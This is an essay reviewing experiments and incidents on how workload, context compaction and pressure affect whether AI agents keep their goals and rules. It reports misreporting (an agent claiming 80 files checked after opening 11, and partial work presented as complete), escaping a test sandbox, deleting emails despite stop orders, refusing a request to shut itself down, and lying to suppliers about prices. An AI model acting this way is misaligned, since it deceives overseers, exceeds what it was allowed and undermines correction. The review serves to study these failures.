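Agents simplify even small choices. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. A higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points for 14 of the models, and by 81 points for o4-mini. When the ratings were equal, most models chose mainly by price, and Llama 4 Maverick favored the cheaper product by 93 points. When both rating and price were equal, many models chose based on the order of the products or a line such as "This product is a best seller!"

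Thirty people who faced the same choices were much less predictable. A better rating shifted their choices by 5 points and a lower price by 9, and neither effect was statistically significant.

An agent that chooses by rating and looks at price only to break a tie is using a shortcut like those Simon described. But the agents had only two products to compare, so they had little need for one. Cherep and colleagues therefore argue that limited attention isn't enough to explain the agents' behavior, and suggest looking at their training data and rewards. If training is the cause, the agents will keep using the shortcut even when their environment isn't overloaded.

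This shortcut doesn't weaken the pursuit of a goal, either. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user had a tight budget, or that the user trusted experts, that consideration dominated the agents' choices and largely suppressed the others. An inbox agent that took this shortcut might treat "on time" as the only thing that matters on Monday and ignore the price of the truck and the drivers' hours. It would search less than a full maximizer but be more single-minded than a person.

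Other agents' choices depend heavily on where a product appears. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight products in two rows of four and shuffled them between trials. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored the top row, but each preferred different columns. They estimated that if Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often near the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and neither did replacing the page with a plain text list. However, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

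In another test, the eight products differed only in rating, with one rated 0.1 stars higher. Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes, as the theory of costly attention predicts. However, a model that was bad at noticing small differences would make the same mistakes, even with more time.

### When a tool stops working

Real agents also face unreliable information. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) adds two kinds of noise to existing tests: vague or changeable users, and tools that fail or return contradictory or partial results. The bad tools reduced performance more than the difficult users did in every model family, although this may be partly because the simulated users were hard to control. As with the faulty cold-store sensor, lower success under noise doesn't mean lower effort.

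In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied what makes an agent stop. Their agents could take up to eight actions to answer a question that required two facts. In some runs, the researchers broke the search tool so that it returned only paragraphs that belonged to other questions. After each result, they asked the agent whether the result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that asking wouldn't affect the run.

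The agents called 97 to 100% of the failing tool's results useless, but mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right, so it had often known enough to answer earlier.

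An agent that decides when to answer only by how many steps it has taken can seem to be reacting to useless results, because these accumulate over time. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step. They took the chance that an agent answers when every result so far has been useless, and subtracted the chance that it answers when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had helped. An agent that gives up on a bad tool should score above zero, and one that only counts steps should score zero. The four open-weight models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. When software made them answer after five useless results, they scored between 0.33 and 0.37.

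Simon's satisficer lowers its aspiration level when it keeps finding nothing, so it would eventually have answered from memory. A maximizer that counts each search against its score would also have stopped. Zhang and colleagues tested this by deducting 0.05 points per search and awarding 1 point for a correct answer. An agent should then search again only if that would raise its chance of answering correctly by more than 5 percentage points. The smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, still searched until their last action. Haiku instead answered nearly every question, which raised its success, but it did so regardless of what its searches found.

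The smaller models also didn't stop for the right reason when they were told how many actions they had. They answered at the eighth action when that was the limit, and at the sixteenth when the researchers doubled it. Their success rate on a failing tool didn't improve.

Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the study, partly based its decisions to stop on the evidence, without being prompted to. The enforced stopping rule raised its overall success only from 63% to 65%, while Haiku's rose from 50% to 60%. Sonnet was tested on only 100 questions, but the comparison suggests that better models may need less help stopping at the right time.

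Developers can also train agents for bad conditions. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) notes that most earlier work only measured the damage from noise, and proposes training agents in noisy environments, which would make noise part of the selection pressure.

### Long histories and rigid habits

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imitated the long record of other jobs that an agent builds up when it works for one company all year. They split web tasks in two and inserted unrelated work between the halves. The second half always depended on the first, as when a user asks an agent to buy "that movie we saved earlier". The full record ran from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

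Agents completed 40 to 50% of the tasks without the unrelated work, and adding it lowered their success rates. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44% to 2.7% at the greatest length, while that of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 46% to 21%. Summarizing the relevant history before each step helped modestly.

For each of the four models, between 75% and 95% of failures were runs that reached the step limit, so these agents rarely failed by settling too early. Many of them kept repeating one ineffective action, even when instructed to recognize such loops and try something else. Others wandered around the wrong website. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes similar behavior in coding agents, which reread files and repeated commands that had already failed.

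A few agents did stop early, but that may not mean they had lowered their standards. One agent, asked to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas, returned to the right website, ran a general search for cruises and declared the task finished. According to Chung and colleagues, it had failed to recall the route. This differs from satisficing, which means knowingly settling for less, because the agent had lost part of the request and may have judged that it had met all of it.

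Agents could also take up the wrong task. An agent that should have been looking for a theme park's map often kept searching for restaurants if that had been the latest unrelated job. It was still pursuing a goal persistently, but not the one its user had given it.

In this experiment, the unrelated work lengthened the record but also left the agent on the wrong website, so it had to remember where to go before it could begin. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) makes a stricter comparison between agents given a history of searches that led nowhere and agents given a neutral history with the same structure and length. The results suggest that failed work can keep an agent on an unproductive path, beyond any effect of length.

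Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, found signs that agents grow more rigid as they work. Their agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, an agent walks around a grid and works out how each of five letters affects its score and energy. The words in GLM-4.5's output generally became more predictable during a run, until a slight reversal near the end. Luo and colleagues call this "in-context locking", meaning that agents become attached to early assumptions and stop exploring properly.

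More predictable wording is weak evidence that an agent has stopped considering alternatives, because an agent that has learned how its tools work will also write more predictable commands. But when Luo and colleagues read through the runs, they also saw agents persist with poor strategies, and the scores are consistent with this. GLM-4.5 earned 34% of the available points with one hidden rule and under 6% with five, even though it could explore for as long as it chose. Requiring longer exploration did not reliably help. GLM-4.5 did better when the software periodically cleared its context window and had it reread its own notes.

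Some models stopped early when Luo and colleagues let them choose when to stop. On a task about alien genetics, DeepSeek-V3 made 12 tool calls instead of 71 and scored slightly higher. This may have been sensible satisficing, since the extra calls hadn't improved its score. Qwen3 also stopped early on a different task, but its score fell by more than 6 points. We therefore can't tell from the number of steps alone whether an agent stopped at a good time.

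Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or by combining several jobs into one, which is closer to the inbox agent's workload. As tasks grew, bad planning and forgotten requirements accounted for a larger share of the failures. Both could weaken an agent's pursuit of a complicated goal, but neither involves the agent deciding to accept a worse result.

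### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only overload and then measures how steadily an agent pursues its goal. InterruptBench changes the goal itself. In Magentic Marketplace, more search results also bring worse offers. Chung and colleagues make the record longer but also move the agent to another website. In UltraHorizon, additional rules also give the agent more to discover.

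The food company's Monday could be a better test. Every run would have the same broken truck, sixty carriers and approval rule, and only the number of irrelevant messages would vary, from none to 140. Some agents would get all the messages before starting work, to separate the effect of interruptions from that of extra text. The experimenters would count the carriers each agent checked and record whether it returned to the deliveries after each message. They would also give it an easy chance to enlarge its budget and record whether it kept to the approval rule, since overload might make an agent stop following a limit before it stops pursuing its goal.

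Then the messages would stop, and the agent would have a quiet hour to arrange another delivery. This second stage matters most because several kinds of agent could behave alike while busy.

| Kind of agent | During the overload | In the quiet hour |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with a fixed threshold | Books the first acceptable carrier | Does the same |
| Maximizer that counts the cost of attention | Checks only a few carriers | Compares many more, and may look for a larger budget |
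| Agent that has lost its goal | Drifts to another task or stops | Does not return to deliveries without a reminder |
| Agent stuck in a habit | Repeats whatever it tried first | Probably continues, unless something clears its record |

Only the first of these would support the thesis that overloaded agents really are satisficers. Even then, the same agent would have to be tested on quiet days from the start, because it might have been a satisficer all along. The experiment should also include a model that researchers have trained to pursue something its users don't want. An agent that shares the company's goal may leave the budget alone because it has no reason to take it.

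## Experiments on whether overload removes goals or limits first

Overload makes an agent safer only if it weakens the agent's goals at least as fast as its limits. If a busy morning makes the inbox agent forget its deliveries, the agent drifts into other work or stops, and the food arrives late. If the agent remembers the deliveries but forgets that outside carriers need approval, it will keep booking trucks without asking anyone.

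Even a modest difference between how often goals and limits are lost compounds over time. Suppose software summarizes the agent's record ten times in a week, and each summary keeps the goal 99% of the time and the approval rule 80% of the time. After ten summaries, the agent has about a 90% chance of still having its goal (0.99¹⁰) and an 11% chance of still having the rule (0.8¹⁰). If the losses are independent, there is an 81% chance that it has the goal without the rule. If the two rates were swapped, it would most likely have the rule without the goal.

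There is some reason to expect overload to remove limits before goals, which is the more dangerous order. Every message about a late truck reminds the agent of its deliveries, but the finance manager states the new rule only once. Interrupted students likewise stuck to their main task and skimmed the messages.

### Rules that summaries leave out

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow their rules after compaction. In each run, the agent learned a rule early on, such as not to send email outside the company. It then did a lot of unrelated work, the software compacted the record into a summary, and someone asked for something the rule forbade, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked whether the agent's action had the forbidden effect. The main experiment covered seven models and nine tasks in 1,323 runs, of which 189 tested ordinary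 compaction.

| Model | Violations with the rule in view | Violations after compaction | Violations with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

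The last column shows how often each model took the prohibited action when it had not been given the rule. Before compaction, the rule prevented violations in 47% of runs across all seven models, and compaction undid almost two-thirds of that effect. DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen attributes this to the summary making the pending task look normal, but each figure comes from only 27 runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

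The agents' violation rate was 0% when another model judged that the rule had stayed in the summary, and 38% when it judged that the rule had dropped out. Those figures include some runs in which Chen deliberately made the rule less likely to stay in. In a check with three judges on 81 runs, the rates were 0% and 40%.

Five of the nine tasks use rules an organization might choose for itself, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write only in English. The other four test basic safety norms, which forbid things models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organization's own rules but by only 6 points for the safety norms. Training builds those norms into the model, so they remain even if the summary omits them.

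So a badly written summary probably won't make a model stop objecting to disabling security controls. But a company controls its agent largely through its own rules, such as spending limits, required approvals and lists of permitted recipients. The finance manager's rule is one of these. A model has no general objection to booking an outside truck, and on most days booking one would be helpful.

### The model or the software around it

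GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, but its compliance depended on the rule being in its summary. When Chen removed the rule by hand, the model violated it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back, the violations stopped. Chen also had three models act on one another's summaries, using only the organization-specific tasks. The table gives the violation rates, each from 15 runs.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
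|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations depended mostly on which model wrote the summary, since every agent did well with GLM's summaries. The model acting on the summary also mattered, although Chen concludes that it didn't. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek did.

The software's settings also made a large difference. When Chen cut the length of the summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment used short summaries on purpose, so a company that allows longer ones should see fewer violations. Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

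Software that always kept the oldest messages had no violations, because the rule was among them. This wouldn't preserve a rule that arrived later. Software that kept only recent messages had the highest violation rate, at 38%.

The simplest remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. Chen's version copies each rule into a protected list and restores it word for word after every compaction. It takes about 47 tokens, and it reduced violations after ordinary compaction to 0% for all seven models, even when the list also held 15 irrelevant rules. In a separate test of whether it made agents too cautious, they completed 99% of permitted actions with the protected list, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the conversation.

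Compaction also did not increase violations of rules in the system message, the standing instructions that many agent programs preserve. It increased violations by 50 points when the same rules came from a user and by 33 points when they came from a tool. The finance manager's email would reach the agent through a tool, so the software would have to move its rule to a protected place. It could do that with "outside carriers now need approval", but it would have more trouble with "let's go easy on outside carriers this month", because Chen's method requires a rule that can be quoted.

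These results suggest that much of the loss is an engineering problem that is easy to fix, but not all agent software includes the fix. With the summarizer from LangMem, a published toolkit for agent memory, even GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 14 of 20 runs.

Chen's experiment can't measure how often an agent would have lost its goal, because the final request restates the task and supplies everything the agent needs. An agent that had forgotten all its earlier work could still complete the task. Chen argues that summaries favor the current task because developers design them to keep work going. This is plausible, but a fair comparison would put the goal and the rule in the same early message and check which one the agent still followed.

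### Prohibitions in long conversations

An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context window. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, a model investigates a fault in a web application. Early in the conversation, it reads a file with eight rules about how to write its replies. Three require something, such as including the incident number, and five forbid something, such as using bullet points. After 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 turns, the user asks for a detailed report, and a program checks the report against the rules.

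The contrast was clearest in Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5. The table shows how often their reports followed two of the rules.

| Turn | Mistral: no bullet points | Mistral: incident number | Qwen: no bullet points | Qwen: incident number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would think that the agent was following its instructions perfectly.

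Gamage's claim that prohibitions decay while requirements persist goes further than the data. Rule-by-rule results over time exist for only four models. Most of the decline came from the ban on bullet points, although Mistral also began to break a ban on code blocks. Both models followed the bans on the word "however" and on the first person at least 90% of the time. Qwen ignored the requirement to end each reply with a short marker in more than half of its reports at every length. Google's Gemma 4 followed all eight rules in every ordinary conversation, regardless of length.

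Gamage thinks the rules get less of the model's attention as the conversation grows, but also discusses the possibility that the model copies its earlier replies. Each reply with the incident number gives it an example to follow in the next. A reply without bullet points leaves no such example, and once a bullet point appears, the model has an example of breaking the rule. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If copying is the main cause, the food company might do better to require an approval number in every booking than to forbid bookings without approval.

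One part of the study nearly tests overload alone. In half of the main trials, Gamage gave the models descriptions of 20 extra tools unrelated to the fault, which added about 10,000 tokens. At turn 5, the extra tools reduced compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. Both models still included the incident number every time. By turn 25, when compliance was already low, the extra tools made almost no difference.

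The content of the clutter seems to matter as well as its length. Gamage gave two other models descriptions of similar length that were less related to running cloud software, and these did much less harm. So 140 messages about carriers and invoices might interfere more with the finance manager's rule than as many about the office party.

All eight rules concern formatting, so breaking them is harmless. Gamage expects rules like "never reveal credentials" to decay in the same way but did not test them. Chen's results suggest that such rules would last longer, at least where training already discourages the behavior they prohibit.

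### When the goal itself drifts

Other experiments measured whether agents keep their goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system message, was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and emails from colleagues supporting the other goal, but no orders to change, along with unrelated technical questions.

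The drift score compares the agent with one under no such pressure. If the undisturbed agent puts 80% of its money into stocks that fit the goal and the pressured agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so the agents largely abandoned it. When the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal, drift nearly disappeared, so much of the stability we might attribute to the agent's character came from one extra reminder.

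In a harder version, the agent had to make money first and switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens.

The agents that failed were supposed to make money to serve a later goal, but they lost that goal and kept trying to make money even after the money had served its purpose. This looks like a small version of the drive for resources in the takeover argument, but it seems to have come mostly from inertia, since agents were worse at selling their old stocks than at avoiding new purchases of the same kind.

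To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and drift was mostly much lower. They then kept the user's messages from that phase but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift rose with the number of replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that drift comes more from agents copying patterns earlier in the conversation than from the amount of text. Copying would also explain why an agent that only had to resist pressure did better than one that had to change course.

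Newer models drift much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original pressure, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations.

The models did worse when they took over from a weaker agent. After GPT-4o-mini had run the fund for 30 rounds and drifted, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B followed its example instead of correcting it. Models that reason before they act resisted this better. But in the hardest version, where the fund had to cut emissions for a long time before switching to profit, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right portfolio within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks they had inherited. A company that uses a cheap model for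 routine work and hands the record to a better one in a crisis could have the same problem.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system message after 15 rounds without mentioning it in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. This is weak evidence that they resisted correction, because they may not have detected the change. Even so, the agent would still be pursuing a goal that the company had withdrawn.

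These results are evidence against the idea that overload protects us by making agents lose their goals. Menon and colleagues point out that the danger from deceptive agents is currently limited because agents can't stick to a goal over a long task. If newer models keep their goals under pressure, that protection is disappearing. However, the experiments only tested goals written into the instructions, so they can't show whether an unwanted goal acquired in training would be equally durable.

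### Balancing tasks that turned into maximizing

An instruction to stop at "enough" is also a limit, and some models fail to keep following it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on four simple tasks that reward balance. Each run had 100 steps. At each step, the model received the current quantities and its reward, then replied with one or two numbers. The table combines details from the paper with the overall verdict on each task's ten runs, taken from the project's code repository (levitation-opensource, *BioBlue*).

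| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows more slowly when less of it is left | Partly failed by taking too little | Partly failed by taking too much |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Build up two stocks, each worth less per unit as it grows | Failed | Failed without a hint to balance them, mostly succeeded with one |

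In one run of the third task, GPT-4o-mini had to keep both quantities near 100. It did reasonably well for a few steps. Later it consumed 15 units of one resource, then 20, then 25, and eventually 325 in a single step. By the end, that quantity was 10,978 above its target, while the other was only 3 above.

In the fourth task, the model could harvest ten units per step. Haiku at first divided them between the two stocks, but from the eleventh step it put all ten into one stock. It finished with 1,076 units of that stock and 154 of the other. If the value of a stock grows with its logarithm, a common way to model diminishing returns, one more unit of the smaller stock would have been worth about seven times as much as one more unit of the larger.

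Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble a runaway optimizer, and in one way they do, because the model pushes a single quantity far past the point where it is useful. But a maximizer would have pursued the reward, and these models lost reward by overshooting. The task also had no obstacles, so we can't tell whether the models would have worked around one. When a model produced a sequence like 15, 20, 25, it could simply have been continuing a pattern.

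The researchers consider this explanation and several others. Models may fall back on "more is better" when uncertain, or training may have rewarded them for a simple sum of several qualities. If the score is A + B, ten units of A are as good as five of each, so the model has no reason to balance them. Copying alone doesn't explain why both models usually managed a single target for 100 steps. Something about having two targets made the difference, although two targets are hardly an overload and the context window was far from full.

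Pihlakas and Kuriakose published no failure rates. Their post about the project, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, written with Datta Gupta, explains that averages would hide the pattern, since one run might overshoot on A and another on B. It adds that some runs succeeded to the end, but a model that had gone wrong usually didn't recover. The two models were small and are now old, and they couldn't use tools or write down their reasoning. BioBlue therefore shows that a model can lose a limit while it keeps acting, but not how often current agents do so.

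Developers may instruct the food company's agent to satisfice by telling it that 95% of orders on time is enough. Even if the agent understands this at first, it may no longer stop at 95% after a hundred similar decisions. In BioBlue, a hint about balance helped a lot, so repeating the target might help here too.

### Pressure to break a rule that the agent remembers

An agent may also break a rule it can still see, because following it would mean giving up too much. *PropensityBench* (2025) applies six kinds of pressure to models, including deadlines, resource shortages and threats to their own survival, and measures how often they choose tools they shouldn't use. Every model chose such tools significantly more often under high pressure than under none.

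Overload produces deadlines and shortages, though it is not the same as either. On Monday, the agent has less time for each order and less money left for trucks. A protected list of rules wouldn't solve this problem, because the agent hasn't forgotten the rules. However, models also chose harmful tools more often when the tools had harmless names, so some models may not have recognized that the tools were harmful. An agent in a hurry might rely on names even more.

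Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show mathematically how scarcity can change an agent's choices without changing its goal. Their agent has a budget, which rises and falls with the rewards it earns:

new budget = old budget + reward, but never less than zero

If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It can't lose more than its budget, so others bear any further loss.

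In their example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves when the budget of goodwill runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The last column is for a final round in which the assistant has 10 points left.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
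| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the moderate answer when it has plenty of goodwill. Once it has only 10 points left, a 100-point penalty can take away only those 10, so the very detailed answer scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 and looks best. In the final round, the assistant switches to this answer as soon as its budget falls below 50.

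A long future has the opposite effect. Suppose that an assistant that survives this round can expect to earn V more points, where V, for simplicity, doesn't depend on the budget. Asking for more detail is safe, so it scores 1 + V, while the very detailed answer scores 9 + 0.95V. Asking is better if V is above 160. The same agent, with the same goal, may therefore be very cautious when it has many points left to earn and reckless when it has almost none.

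This model assumes that agents calculate their expected reward, which real language models may not do. If the inbox agent does, the company could make it more dangerous by threatening to replace it that evening unless all nine orders arrive, because the agent would then have little left to lose. The company would still have to pay for a spoiled load or a forged approval.

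## How deployed agents behave and whether overload is a lasting limit

Companies already give AI agents jobs much like handling the food company's inbox. Most evidence about the results comes from journalists, users and the companies that sell the agents, so nobody varied the workload while holding everything else constant. But some of these agents deal with real customers, deadlines and money, which most experiments leave out.

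An agent that falls short of its goal may have settled for a good-enough result, become confused, or tried to look successful. An agent that settled has no reason to hide where it stopped, and a confused agent reports what it mistakenly believes. An agent that optimizes for looking successful puts its effort into appearing to have finished.

### Dozens of requests at once

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the closest real case to the overloaded Monday. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, assigned its agent Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. About 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* sent it requests and tried to make it fail. With dozens of requests arriving at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It rushed to order everything the night before the conference,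 and the supplies arrived barely in time.

The false notes look like confusion, because Vendo went back and placed the orders, while an agent aiming only to appear successful could have left the notes alone. Overload made Vendo's records unreliable, but it kept pursuing its goal. It also still refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead with instructions to treat a request as official.

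One staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused that too. Lichtenberg reports no reason for the refusal. It would be worrying if the agent was protecting its task, but much less so if it thought the request was another trick like the letter. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the agent is very good with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred things in parallel.

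### Eighty files, eleven opened

A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files and told it to go through each one, list the problems and fix what it could. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand account of one user's experience, which Nolan (2026) heard from Stuart Russell and reported in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*.

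Stopping after 11 files could be satisficing, but a satisficer would have reported 11. The agent may also have been confused, for example if compaction had removed the record of which files it had opened. The full report makes confusion less likely, though language models sometimes invent details without aiming to mislead.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a much longer account of such behavior in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in 2026. On large tasks, the models often skipped the harder parts and presented the rest as complete. When Greenblatt asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered at once that they hadn't, so the information was available to them but missing from their reports.

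In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its functions. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and doubts that one coherent goal drives it. A more likely cause is a collection of habits that training rewarded because graders couldn't easily check the work. If so, the models put less effort into the task but still put some into the write-up. They still exert optimization pressure, but part of it is directed at something other than what the user wanted.

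Overload may still influence when agents stop early. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window filled up, and Greenblatt suspects it had learned in training that running out of space was risky. Opus 4.6 has a million-token window, five times as large, but tended to stop early after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. The models also gave "time constraints" as an excuse when there were none. An agent can apparently learn to act as if it were overloaded and keep doing so when it has plenty of time.

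Greenblatt warns that these problems are probably rarer in ordinary use, because his tasks were often very difficult and hard to check, and the agents often worked on them unsupervised for long periods.

Developers can also reduce an agent's effort by accident. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the agent was ending its reasoning early and choosing the easiest action instead of the best. According to Nolan, Anthropic traced the behavior to several programming problems, including a change meant to shorten the model's answers. In terms of the theory of costly attention, Anthropic had increased the penalty on thinking and could reduce it again.

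A model that cuts corners on one task can also put great effort into another. Nolan reports that two OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke out of their closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they had inferred that the test answers might be there. Both this hack and the low effort of opening only 11 files could come from an agent that optimizes more for its score than for doing the work well.

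Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays a case that looks more like satisficing. A developer used GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, and every feature of the product stopped working. The model had switched off the insecure features and marked them to be turned back on after the fixes. This loosely met a security standard, since a feature that is off can't be attacked, and the marks made the shortcut easy to see.

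### An instruction lost in compaction

Compaction made agents break rules in experiments, and it may have done the same to an agent used by Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. Yue connected an agent program called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing without permission. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue says the agent then lost the instruction.

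The agent started deleting emails. In messages that Willison reproduces, Yue told it "Do not do that" and then twice ordered it to stop, all within about two minutes. The agent continued, and its commands included a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old.

If Yue is right, the agent lost its limit but kept its goal, which is more dangerous than the reverse. But the diagnosis is Yue's own. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue mentions deleting all the "be proactive" instructions that were easy to find and wonders whether one remained. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also presents the lost instruction as something Yue reported, so the case is plausible but unconfirmed.

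Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent didn't follow the new orders to stop. The software may not have delivered them until a batch of commands had finished, which would be easy to fix. If the model read them and continued anyway, the problem is much more serious.

### Running a shop for a year

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an AI agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first, Claudius was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it lost money. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it for free. It announced a plan to abolish discount codes, then offered them again within days.

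Claudius looks like a very weak optimizer, but it may have been following a different goal. Anthropic suspected that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests, and they kept asking for discounts. Memory was also a problem because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window, so Claudius had to rely on notes.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a customer database, better stock records and reminders. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Staff could still talk Claudius into bad ideas, such as an illegal contract for onions, but much of its weakness at running the business had lasted only months.

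Andon Labs also built a simulated version of the job. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or fell into loops of irrelevant messages, from which they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as possible. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The best agents use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. The balances below are rounded averages from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

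| Model | Money after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Even the best agent makes only a quarter of that. Like the retail chains with uniform prices, these agents earn far less than they could but still pursue profit all year, so an agent can pursue a goal consistently without coming close to maximizing it.

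Several of them also broke limits to do it. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run, it paid $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. Forgetting doesn't explain these cases, because Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was still in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

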